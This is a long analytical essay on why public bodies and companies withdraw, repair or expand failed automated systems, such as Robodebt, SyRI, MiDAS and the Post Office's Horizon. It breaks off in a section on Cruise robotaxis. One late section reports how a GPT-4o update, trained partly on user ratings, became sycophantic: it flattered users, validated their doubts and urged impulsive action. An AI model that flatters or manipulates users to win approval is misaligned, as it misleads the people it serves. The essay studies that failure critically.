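In 2020 the Data Justice Lab, a research group, looked for automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The team asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched news reports and official documents by keyword (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022, *Automating Public Services*). They found 61 systems, 33 of them in North America. Across all regions, 32 were in policing and law.

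| Stage at which the system stopped | Systems |
|---|---|
| Development or investigation | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After use began | 31 |
| Ban or moratorium in advance | 18 |

Many of the 18 advance bans concern facial recognition, and police in some of those places may already have tried it through an outside supplier. New Orleans passed its ban three months after the team stopped collecting data, and later partly repealed it. If any of the 18 bans has also been partly repealed, it is still listed in the collection as a cancellation.

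The team also recorded what had influenced each decision. One system could have several factors.

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
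| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Supplier withdrew the product | 3 |

Doubts about effectiveness top the list, which suggests that officials give up a system more readily when it doesn't work than when it is unfair. But it is also easier for officials to say that a system didn't work than that it was unlawful. After a court ruled against SyRI, the Dutch system for finding benefit fraud, state secretary Tamara van Ark said she would not appeal because SyRI had not been effective. The team relied on public documents for most systems and warns that it could not be certain which factors mattered, especially whether media coverage did.

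Of the 31 systems that public bodies cancelled after use began, 17 (55%) had received critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. Judging whether coverage helps to end a system also requires knowing what share of the surviving systems had received it. If that share were also 55%, there would be no sign that coverage made a difference.

The court cases show how much it matters that systems still in use are missing from these collections. The 19 instances of legal action include nine bans by city councils and ten lawsuits or formal complaints. Eight of the ten succeeded, one was still pending, and in the other the authority stopped the system before a hearing. No challenger lost, because a public body that wins in court usually keeps its system, which then never enters a list of cancellations. The Metropolitan Police won a case over live facial recognition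 in 2026 and kept its system.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson and colleagues included systems that survived. They reviewed every incident posted in three databases before 2024, consulted activists and academics, and searched for cases outside the United States and Europe. They then chose 40 campaigns across many fields, each with enough documents to build a timeline. The owners had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using the other 16.

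The campaigns tended to pass through six phases, though some skipped a phase or went back to an earlier one:

1. **Discovery:** people learn that the system exists or that it does harm.
2. **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence, for example by testing the system or requesting official records.
3. **Dissemination:** they take their criticism to the press, social media or the street.
4. **Dialogue:** the owner responds, sometimes with a denial that it later retracts.
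5. **Decision:** the owner keeps, repairs or abandons the system, or a court or legislature ends it.
6. **Death:** the owner moves its work off the system, and the people it harmed seek redress.

Robodebt went through the first three phases within months of its full launch, but the first decision was only a repair.

Johnson and colleagues then identified seven factors that bear on whether and how fast a system falls:

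- whether people use it themselves or are merely subject to it
- what its owner says it is for
- how much else depends on it
- whether the public knows that it exists
- whether outsiders can test it
- how visible the criticism is
- how receptive lawmakers are, and whom the law holds liable

These factors come mainly from comparing systems that owners dropped within days with others that lasted months or years, so they explain how quickly a system was dropped better than why it survived. Consumer products were dropped faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to drop than software built into a bureaucracy. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people on Medicaid, and when a court struck it down, officials had to rush to train human assessors. Publicity could end a system very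 quickly. Oregon had piloted a child welfare tool for four years and decided to stop using it two weeks after an Associated Press investigation.

Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. When courts or regulators forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they secured a settlement. The delay may come from the owners rather than the litigation, because people sue when an owner refuses to give way. Without a lawsuit, some of these systems might have run even longer.

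### The same systems measured at other levels

Redden and colleagues list SyRI, Robodebt and MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system, as cancelled. At the level of the function that did the harm, that is right. The picture is different higher up:

| | Harmful function | System | Agency | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Withdrawal, 2019 | Withdrawal | Jobseeker penalties due to resume after repair | Expansion in aged care |
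| SyRI | Withdrawal, 2020 | Withdrawal | Ministry interested in a new tool | New data-pooling law, with more supervision |
| MiDAS | Withdrawal, 2015 | Repair, then replacement in 2026 | Automated screening of claims, but no automatic fraud findings | Unclear |

Redden and colleagues report that van Ark, in the letter announcing that she would not appeal over SyRI, also expressed interest in a new instrument and in using technology to combat fraud with adequate privacy safeguards. In their case study of MiDAS, they describe only the automated fraud assessments as cancelled, but elsewhere they write that Michigan stopped using the system itself. They finished collecting data in September 2020, so they could not have known that MiDAS would run for six more years or that Australia would take the override away from aged care assessors.

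Johnson and colleagues count a product as abandoned if at least one customer permanently stopped using it. They therefore count PredPol as abandoned, although other police departments kept using it. That rule would seem reasonable to a campaigner in Los Angeles, which did give up the product, but it is little help in judging whether predictive policing declined.

### Why neither collection gives a rate

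The rate of withdrawal is the share of visible failures that ended in withdrawal. Redden and colleagues collected only systems that had stopped, so their collection gives an incomplete count of those withdrawals and no total for visible failures.

Suppose that all 31 systems cancelled after use began were visible failures. The rate then depends entirely on how many others failed in the same places and years and carried on:

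| Failed and cancelled | Failed and carried on | All failures | Rate of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 21 | 52 | 60% |
| 31 | 486 | 517 | 6% |

Governments usually abandon failed systems in the first row and rarely do in the second, but the researchers would have found the same 31 systems in both cases.

Both rows are conceivable. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's federal register of AI systems, counts 409 systems across 42 departments and agencies. That count includes early projects but covers only one national government, so there could be several hundred failures across all the countries that the Data Justice Lab searched. The register lists systems whether or not they have failed, so it can't show how many have.

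The number of cancelled systems is uncertain too. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, and agencies can end a system without telling anyone. The Dutch police's crime forecasting system had been gone for ten weeks before a newspaper noticed.

Johnson and colleagues chose their 40 cases for variety and good documentation, so their proportion of 24 out of 40, which is also 60%, can't be taken as a general rate. A different choice of cases could have produced a different proportion. They also included only systems that had faced a campaign, or at least critics who wanted the system gone. Campaigners may concentrate on the worst systems, which owners are more likely to drop, or on the most entrenched ones, which owners are more likely to keep.

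### Larger databases from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since analysed much larger collections of AI incidents, though none of the three studies described here follows systems for years after they fail. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched 2,109 entries in a public repository of incidents and controversies for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" in the field that records the operator's response. They found 143 matches and, after checking each one, kept 91, or 4.3% of all entries.

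This figure probably understates the rate of withdrawal, so it supports the 6% world less than it appears to. Volunteers compile the entries from public reports, and may not update one when an operator drops a system years later. Some incidents also have no operator who could withdraw anything. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that 9.4% of incidents in a similar database, the AI Incident Database, had neither a known developer nor a known operator, and that most of these involved deepfakes.

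The 52 entries that Chappidi and Singh rejected are as interesting as those they kept. Some had nothing to do with an AI system. In others the operator had updated the system or brought it back:

- Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later resumed driving in Pittsburgh.
- Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it.
- HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed its analysis of faces and kept the rest.

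They conclude that a return is a likely outcome. An early report of a suspension is therefore weak evidence of a withdrawal.

Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who build or manage AI systems. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 abandonments in the repository, but to only 3 of the 17 cases in the survey. Those 17 were 12 systems that the organisation had abandoned and 5 that the respondent thought it should have. Practical problems such as poor data, cost and lack of staff were the main reasons. The survey had only 28 usable responses, but the gap suggests that the apparent reasons for abandonment depend heavily on where one looks, since a repository of scandals contains mostly systems that ended in scandal.

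Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to extract reported responses to incidents from 9,705 entries in three databases. The model found at least one response in about 71% of the entries. But the researchers used only one news article per entry, normally the first one linked, and did not check whether anyone carried out the reported responses. A first article about Robodebt would have contained the government's defence of the scheme, and one about Williams's arrest could not have mentioned a settlement reached four years later.

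Official explanations are rare. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents, of which 48 had a report tagged as a response. Only five of those reports were official statements that the developer or operator volunteered. All five expressed an intention to improve, but none explained what the organisation had learned. They also found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users. That would fit the benefit cases, in which claimants complained for years before anything changed.

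A better dataset would list every failure as it became public, perhaps from auditors' and ombudsmen's reports, regardless of what happened next. Researchers would then check each system at all four levels after a fixed time, say five years. The work would be slow, but they can calculate a rate only from a list drawn up before the outcomes are known.

### What remains after a withdrawal

Even a complete withdrawal doesn't return an institution to where it was. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, gives the name "AI debris" to whatever a system leaves behind that continues to affect decisions, trust or people's lives, and distinguishes six kinds:

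| Kind | What remains |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The public's distrust of the institution |
| Accountability | Harm that nobody is responsible for putting right |
| Capability | Staff who can no longer do the work themselves |
| Data | Records that still contain the system's classifications |
| Procedure | Routines that still assume the system's results |
| Equity | People who still bear the harm it did them |

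Frimpong's conceptual paper illustrates the idea with two cases and does not measure how common any of the six kinds is. One case is Amazon's experimental tool for scoring job applicants, which learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows whether the tool changed how Amazon's recruiters judged applicants after the company dropped it. The other case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, is much better documented. The state had taken more than 1,600 children from affected families, and switching off a risk model could not reunite them.

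Johnson and colleagues supply broader evidence for one part of the idea. Most owners in their collection who abandoned a system after using it did not reopen its past decisions. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not look again at CVs that software had rejected, and agencies did not reopen child welfare cases that it had helped to close. But England's exam boards reissued every grade, and Michigan reviewed its fraud findings under pressure from a lawsuit.

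The debris a failed system leaves behind can also make automation more likely to return. If an agency has lost the staff who did the work by hand, a new system may be the quickest way to keep the service running. The agency can also train the new system on records of people the old one flagged as suspicious, much as the Dutch tax authority's list of suspects fed its risk models.

Frimpong proposes a checklist for shutting systems down. The institution would preserve the system's decisions, look for contaminated records, test whether staff can still do the job, keep accepting complaints and name an official responsible for the remaining harm. Frimpong recognizes that the plan is weak because it requires an institution to collect evidence against itself. Few would do this voluntarily, so regulators or large buyers' contracts would have to require it, with some legal protection for those who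 report their failures honestly.

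## Explanations for expansion, tested against the cases

The government cases differ in who suffered from the errors, how they affected the budget, and how easily officials could manage without the software. Any of these differences might explain why one institution gave up its system and another kept it.

| System | Who bore the errors | Effect of errors on the budget | Fallback for the harmful function | Who outside could stop it |
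|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Welfare recipients | Raised money until the refunds | Manual review, at the cost of much of the saving | Federal Court |
| Australian aged care tool | Older people | Saves money when it underestimates need | Assessors' own judgement | Parliament |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, especially foreign ones | Raised money until the compensation | Officials choosing files | Courts, data protection regulator |
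| MiDAS, Michigan | Unemployed claimants | Raised money until the refunds | Examiners | Courts, state legislature |
| Exam grading, England | Students | None | Teachers' grades, already on file | Courts |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Welfare applicants | Cost money through needless investigations | Caseworkers | City council |
| Face searches, Detroit | People wrongly arrested | Cost money through settlements | Ordinary detective work | Federal court |
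| Facial recognition, New Orleans | People wrongly matched | None known | Ordinary detective work | City council, for the city's own police |

The responses at each level were these:

| System | Function | System | Agency | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Withdrawal | Withdrawal | Jobseeker penalties to resume after repair | Expansion |
| Australian aged care tool | Repair planned | Repair planned | Too early to say | Too early to say |
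| Dutch childcare benefits | Withdrawal | Repair | Modest expansion | Expansion |
| MiDAS | Withdrawal | Repair, then replacement | Automated screening restored | Unclear |
| Exam grading, England | Withdrawal | Withdrawal | Older statistical method kept | Unclear |
| Smart Check | Withdrawal | Withdrawal | Modest expansion | Expansion nationally |
| Detroit | Repair | Repair | Unclear | Federal expansion planned |
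| New Orleans | Withdrawal, then return | Withdrawal, then return | Private live alerts, now paused | Federal expansion planned |

Every harmful function had some fallback, so having a fallback can't explain why the responses differed, though its cost might. The errors of Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefits system brought in money, and their harmful functions ran for between 22 months and seven years. The errors in England and Amsterdam brought in no money, and officials stopped both systems within months. But those two systems were also new, so the comparison can't show whether money or age made the difference.

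The government column varies much less. No government clearly automated less after a failure, and several automated more. A feature that only some of the cases share is unlikely to be the main reason for this pattern. An explanation may therefore account for what happened in a single function but not across a whole government.

### Escalation of commitment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested the idea that people put more into a failing plan when they chose it themselves, because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. Business students played an executive of a company in decline. They chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research, and then saw five years of results. Half learned that their division had done badly and half that it had done well. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions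 as they liked. A second group skipped the first choice and heard that somebody else had made it. The students gave these average shares of the $20 million to the division chosen earlier:

| | Chose the division themselves | Someone else had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| It had done badly | 64.8% | About 47% |
| It had done well | 46.0% | About 42% |

The students gave by far the most to a failing division they had picked themselves. But Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) point out in *Escalation Bias* that the students had too little information to know which division deserved the money, so nobody can say they chose wrongly. A struggling division may even be the better place for new money.

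Later experiments have given mixed results. Many found the effect again, and by 1993 Armstrong and colleagues knew of only one direct replication that had not. But Armstrong's team found little sign of it when they used Staw's materials, changed the decision to one about advertising or product design, and let everyone make the first choice. Over seven comparisons with 365 people, participants gave their earlier choice an average of 54.1% after bad results and about 55% after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated both halves of Staw's design in Polish, also with 365 people. Their participants gave more to the successful division, regardless of who had chosen it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a mixed result from 2022. The preregistered *A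 Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

The role of personal responsibility is therefore uncertain, but there is stronger evidence for escalation in general. Sleesman and colleagues reviewed over 160 studies in 2012 and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money and time. For *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), Keil, Mann and Rai surveyed professional auditors of information systems and estimated that 30–40% of projects escalate to some degree. They then tested which of four theories best separated these projects from the others. The need to justify an earlier choice helped separate them, but the best predictor was the pull of a project that seems nearly finished, which correctly classified more than 70% of both the projects that escalated and those that did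 not.

Keil and colleagues also describe two ways bad news fails to stop a project. Subordinates may hide it from their superiors, or superiors may hear it and discount it. Robodebt had both problems. Staff did not send Kathryn Campbell the brief on the pilot, and she later told officials to stop work on legal advice.

Robodebt also fits escalation because the people who had launched the scheme defended it, while Renée Leon, a secretary who hadn't launched it, took the first steps to end it. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management of Escalation* found conditional support, in a working organisation, for giving the later decision to someone other than the person who made the first one.

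Escalation can explain why the people who chose a failing system protect it, but not why their successors and opponents build the next one. The Labor government that removed the aged care override had set up the Royal Commission into Robodebt, so it had no earlier choice of its own to justify. Julia Dale, who signed off on Michigan's new system, had not chosen MiDAS either.

### Dependence on the system

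The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how a technology that gets ahead early, perhaps by luck, can keep its lead over a better rival because each new user makes it more attractive to the next. Something similar can happen inside one institution. Staff who knew the manual procedure leave, other software comes to rely on the system's data, and soon only the supplier understands the code.

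The Post Office, a state-owned company in the UK, has used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, since 1999. Most branches belong to self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the missing money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. According to Asian Trader's *Post Office Horizon scandal victims criticise £40M Fujitsu contract extension*, it wrongly prosecuted at least 900 people over shortfalls caused by software faults. The Independent reports that some went to prison or lost everything they had, and that some took their own lives. The wrongful convictions date from 1999 to 2015, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

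In a group lawsuit that ended in 2019, subpostmasters proved that Horizon's errors had caused shortfalls. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that six years later thousands of branches were still using Horizon and it was still producing discrepancies. The Post Office first looked for other suppliers in 2012. Since then it has spent more than £600 million extending Fujitsu's contract, out of £2.5 billion since 1999, according to Asian Trader. It acquired rights to some of the software only in 2023, for £10 million. Jason Coyne, a computer expert who was one of the first to identify Horizon's flaws, called it "utter madness" to rely on a system the Post Office didn't fully own.

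Replacing Horizon has gone slowly. The Post Office first tried to build a successor itself. In 2024, AOL's *Scandal-hit Horizon may operate in post offices for five more years* reported that the Post Office had moved the deadline to 2030 and asked the Treasury for another £1 billion. In June 2026 it delayed signing the contract for a new till system for the third time, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). OneView Commerce (2026), an American software company, announced in August that it had won the contract. Fujitsu's contract now runs to 31 March 2027. The Post Office explained in its procurement notice that it needed the extra year for continuity and might need another six to twelve months after that.

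The Post Office says it is paying £41 million for the extra year. At that price, £1 billion would buy 24 more years of Horizon. The comparison is crude because it leaves out the cost of further errors, and because the £1 billion would have paid for much more than a contract with Fujitsu. But it helps explain why each one-year extension can look cheap, even to managers who want to get rid of the system.

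MiDAS also fits the dependence explanation. Michigan could hand fraud findings back to its examiners in 2015, but it couldn't pay claims without the software, which took another 11 years to replace. At the Post Office, the prosecutions ended but the accounting system stayed. Both institutions gave up the function they could do without and kept the rest.

Dependence can make a system hard to remove, but it doesn't explain the case of Australia's aged care tool. When the government stopped assessors from changing the tool's result, the department still had enough people who could judge how much care someone needed.

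### Savings now, costs later

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analysed what happens when one person decides on behalf of another. The person deciding usually knows more and bears only part of the consequences, and so may make choices the other would reject. Delay adds to this problem in government, where a budget counts the savings from a new system when ministers announce it, but refunds and compensation may fall to somebody else years later.

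The Australian government included Robodebt's savings in its budget in May 2015. Refunds began in 2020 and the last settlement came in 2025, after three changes of prime minister. Michigan's unemployment agency could spend penalty income on its own administration long before anyone had checked whether the fraud findings were right. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) puts the Post Office compensation at more than £1.7 billion by October 2026, with 87% of claims settled. That June, a parliamentary committee was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment.

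Some of the harm a system does never appears in any budget. Nobody billed the department for the hours that Robodebt's recipients spent looking for old payslips, or for the distress of people who paid debts they didn't owe. If the forecast had included this harm, the predicted saving would have been smaller.

Michigan provides something close to a test, because the 2017 laws cut the penalties while the software stayed in place. In 2018 the agency imposed only $36,756 in penalties. But by then staff also had to make every fraud finding, and that alone might have reduced the total sharply. The two changes came too close together to separate their effects.

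Financial gain doesn't explain why New Orleans police asked for facial recognition software back, since they earned nothing from a match. Amsterdam is a weaker counterexample. The city gave up Smart Check despite expecting it to save €2.4 million a year, but those savings depended on the model being better than caseworkers, which the pilot had made doubtful. Robodebt, by contrast, could bring in money however inaccurate its debts were, provided that people paid.

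### Blame that points to a better system

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. An institution therefore has reason to blame a failure on something other than its own judgement. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a version of this in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled. In the cases here, institutions more often blamed a missing law, a missing check or an old product, each of which can be fixed without abandoning automation.

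| Case | Fault that officials accepted or named | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No legal basis for the debts | Laws that authorise later systems |
| SyRI, the Dutch fraud system | Too little protection for privacy | A data-pooling law with more supervision |
| MiDAS in the pandemic | An inflexible product and a slow vendor | A new product from Deloitte |
| Detroit's face searches | No policy, untrained officers | A stricter policy |
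| Exam grading in England | The algorithm | Teachers' grades |

England differs from the other cases. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". That was unfair to Ofqual, but it left no obvious role for a better algorithm the next year. If the remedy depends on what officials blame, they should be more likely to expand a system when they blame one missing part than when they blame the whole idea.

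However, institutions may already have a remedy in mind and choose the fault that suits it. Dutch officials began work on their data-pooling bill before the court ruled against SyRI, so the ruling can't have given them the idea. The order of events in the other cases is less clear.

A diagnosis that suits an institution can still be true. Robodebt did lack a legal basis, and the Royal Commission recommended a better legal framework, not an end to automation. The Post Office case is less clear. Replacing Horizon will remove a faulty program, but the government has announced an investigation into software that branches used before Horizon, and Computer Weekly mentions reports of major problems with another program, ECCO+. If those programs also produced false shortfalls, the deeper fault was the Post Office's habit of believing its software over its subpostmasters, which a new till system wouldn't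 correct.

### Automation as a sign of good administration

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many procedures because the people around them regard those procedures as modern and rational, whether or not they improve the work. An organisation can gain support and money this way while its staff carry on much as before. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, argued that organisations in the same field come to resemble each other because they face pressure from governments and funders, copy each other when unsure what works, and employ professionals who have learned the same methods.

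On this view, a public failure discredits one product but not the belief in automation. The Australian government's response to the Robodebt inquiry fits, since ministers accepted the recommendations and praised automation in the same document. Michigan's choice of a supplier that already served 15 other states might also be imitation, but it might equally be caution, because a product that has run elsewhere is less risky than an untried one.

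Robodebt is a poor fit for the idea that institutions expand automated systems to look modern. An institution with that motive would advertise its method, but the officials who drafted the Cabinet proposal left out income averaging. They wanted the savings. The Dutch probation service also gained little prestige from formulas that almost nobody outside it had heard of.

The theory is hard to refute because seeking legitimacy can lead an institution either to expand a system or to withdraw it. Amsterdam tried to build a fair and open system, partly to win public trust, and stopped it when Rutger Groot Wassink thought he could no longer defend it. The Dutch police dropped their crime forecasts after tightening their standards for algorithms. If a government expands automation to look competent and withdraws it to look responsible, the theory can't predict which it will do until someone has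 separately established what the public and the profession admire at that moment. The sources on these cases include no measure of this.

### When expansion is the right decision

An institution may also automate more after a failure because the repaired system is better than the alternative. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and found that simple formulas predicted at least as well as trained clinicians in nearly all of them. People can also overreact to a machine's mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

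The Boeing 737 MAX is a good example of a justified return, although an airliner makes no decisions about people. Its flight software included a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down repeatedly when a single sensor reported that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. A US House committee revealed that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let it keep flying after the first, despite estimating in December 2018 that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software.

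Boeing then changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once each time the aircraft climbs too steeply, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull back. The FAA required simulator training for pilots and allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. In the following four years investigators traced no crash to MCAS. In January 2024, however, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX because workers had not refitted its bolts. The fault was unrelated to the software, but it showed that fixing one flaw is weak evidence about the rest of a manufacturer's work.

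Boeing had to satisfy the regulator before the aircraft could return to service, whereas people harmed by benefit systems usually have to prove the harm while the software keeps running. The grounding also cost Boeing about $20 billion, so the company that made the error bore much of the loss.

Among the government cases, Michigan's fits best. After losing money to imposters during the pandemic, the state brought back automated screening, which was useful, without the function that had caused harm.

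The 2017 repair of Robodebt doesn't fit this explanation, because the government kept the averaging that made the debts wrong. The Australian government also can't yet show that its aged care tool does better without the override, because it hasn't published a comparison of how people fare under the tool and under assessors' judgement. Amsterdam did run a rough comparison, and its model did hardly better than the caseworkers. If the other governments had run such trials first, it would be much easier to say which of their expansions were right.

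### A decision rule, with Robodebt's figures

Part of this argument fits in a line of algebra. Suppose an institution looks only at its own money. It gains by continuing with a system if

S + C > p × L

where S is the saving it still expects, C is the cost of going back to the old way of working, p is the probability that a court or inquiry will hold it liable, and L is what it would then have to pay. The break-even probability is (S + C) / L. Below it, continuing pays.

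For Robodebt, S was at most A$1.7 billion, the amount forecast from the whole package in the 2015 budget. C is unknown, so it is set to zero below, which makes continuing look less attractive than it was. L depends on how far ahead officials looked. It was about A$1.75 billion if they expected at worst to repay and cancel the debts, and A$2.4 billion with the two settlements included.

| Expected saving | Expected liability | Break-even probability |
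|---|---|---|
| A$1.7 billion (forecast) | A$1.75 billion (refunds and cancelled debts) | 97% |
| A$1.7 billion (forecast) | A$2.4 billion (everything) | 71% |
| A$0.41 billion (the saving in the commission's accounts) | A$2.4 billion (everything) | 17% |

In the first row, an institution that considers only its own money would continue until it was almost certain to lose, because at worst it would have to refund what it had taken. Compensation on top of the refunds lowers that threshold to 71%. An honest forecast of the savings lowers it much further, though perhaps not quite to 17%, because that row counts some of the loss twice if the recorded saving already allows for the refunds.

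The rule fits the end of the scheme. The government had received warnings since 2014, but it could still hope that no court would rule on them. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General's advice pushed p close to 1, and the minister announced the change two months later. There is no sign that any official made this calculation, though Campbell stopped the legal advice, which suggests that she paid some attention to p.

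Stopping can also make an institution more likely to be held liable for what it has already done, because it looks like an admission. About 19% of Robodebt's published reviews took place under the version that ran until early 2017, so roughly A$0.46 billion of the eventual A$2.4 billion might belong to that period. Suppose the chance of being held liable was 30% if the government carried on and 90% if it stopped. The expected liability was then 0.3 × 2.4 = A$0.72 billion for carrying on and 0.9 × 0.46 = A$0.41 billion for stopping, so carrying on would have been favoured if it saved more than the difference of A$0.31 billion. The two probabilities are guesses, but whatever their exact values, the more stopping looks like an admission, the stronger the reason to carry on.

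The rule also assumes that whoever decides will pay. If ministers expect a later government to pay nine-tenths of the liability, they will count L as only A$0.24 billion. Even the A$0.41 billion saving would then justify continuing when a loss in court was certain.

At the Post Office, most of the liability comes from past prosecutions, which it must pay for whether or not it keeps Horizon. Only new errors add to L, and C is enormous, so keeping the system is the better choice under the rule. In England's grading case, there were no savings to lose, C was small because the teachers' grades were on file, and the political damage was immediate.

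The rule describes what an institution gains, not what it ought to do. It leaves out every harm the institution never has to pay for, such as when someone pays a debt they didn't owe and never contests it. A public body should count those harms too, and counting them would have made stopping Robodebt the better choice much earlier.

### Which explanations survive

Delayed costs and dependence hold up best, the first for individual functions and the second for whole systems. Delayed costs help explain why harmful functions in benefit systems ran for so long, and why they ended once a court or a regulator made the costs certain. They don't explain facial recognition, where accuracy and a supply from outside agencies seem to matter more. Dependence explains why Horizon and MiDAS stayed in use after the functions that made them notorious had ended. It explains little about systems that an institution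 could easily drop.

Escalation of commitment still plays a smaller role. It fits the people who defended Robodebt, but they also had the scheme's savings and their own careers to protect, and those motives would have produced the same behaviour without any need to justify a past choice. Staw's experiment could separate self-justification from other motives because only some of the students had made the original decision. The closest comparison in the cases is a change of leadership, and Robodebt continued for two years after Leon arrived at Human Services.

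The cases don't show whether blame, legitimacy or real improvement best explains expansion across a whole government. All three predict that a government will automate more after a failure, but it might simply have done so anyway. Each explanation should leave different evidence. A government that expands automation because the new system is better should have a comparison with the old way of working, and only Michigan's losses in the pandemic come close to one. A government that expands because it has blamed one missing part should fix that part and little else, as Australia did when it wrote Robodebt's lessons into its rules on disability debts but not into its assessments. If agencies expand automation for legitimacy, they should adopt and praise systems without ever measuring them. There are several such systems, but a government in a hurry to save money would also neglect to measure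 them.

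## How organisations have responded to failures of advanced AI so far

Companies that sell advanced AI, meaning large learned models that hold conversations, drive cars or carry out long tasks alone, have often acted within days of a failure. They mostly repaired the system, and several were offering something more capable within months. They might have been expected to give up faulty systems sooner than governments, because they usually keep the last version that worked and their customers can leave, whereas most of the government cases involved software that people could not refuse.

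### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April the company finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made its answers far too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

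OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to give more of the kind that score well. The score is a weighted sum of several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an example with invented numbers, a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the company's main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and users' approval has a weight of 0.3, the honest answer scores higher overall, 9.5 to 8.7. If the weight on approval is 0.7, the flattering answer scores higher, 12.3 to 11.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI thought that several changes had together weakened its main signal in roughly this way.

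Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, though none measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. Users' approval had helped cause the flattery, so it was a poor way to detect the problem.

Only OpenAI could have stopped the update quickly, and it did. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. England's exam regulator had also reversed its decision in four days, and it too had a fallback ready. OpenAI's fallback had far less serious consequences than the regulator's, which left inflated grades.

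OpenAI promised to hold back future models over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, since they see only the models it releases.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found cold. The backlash forced the company to bring GPT-4o back, according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). That was probably hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

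Nobody campaigned to bring Robodebt back. Customer complaints work badly against a product that harms people who enjoy it, though they can remove one that annoys people. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* responded to a New York Times article about people who had spiralled after talking to a chatbot. It is hard to establish how much the chatbot's flattery contributed in any one case, because some of these people might have become unwell anyway.

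### Cruise and the other robotaxis

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fox Business' *California suspends Cruise's autonomous robotaxis* reports that the car failed to stop in time and came to rest on top of her. It also dragged her 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023), as it tried to pull over.

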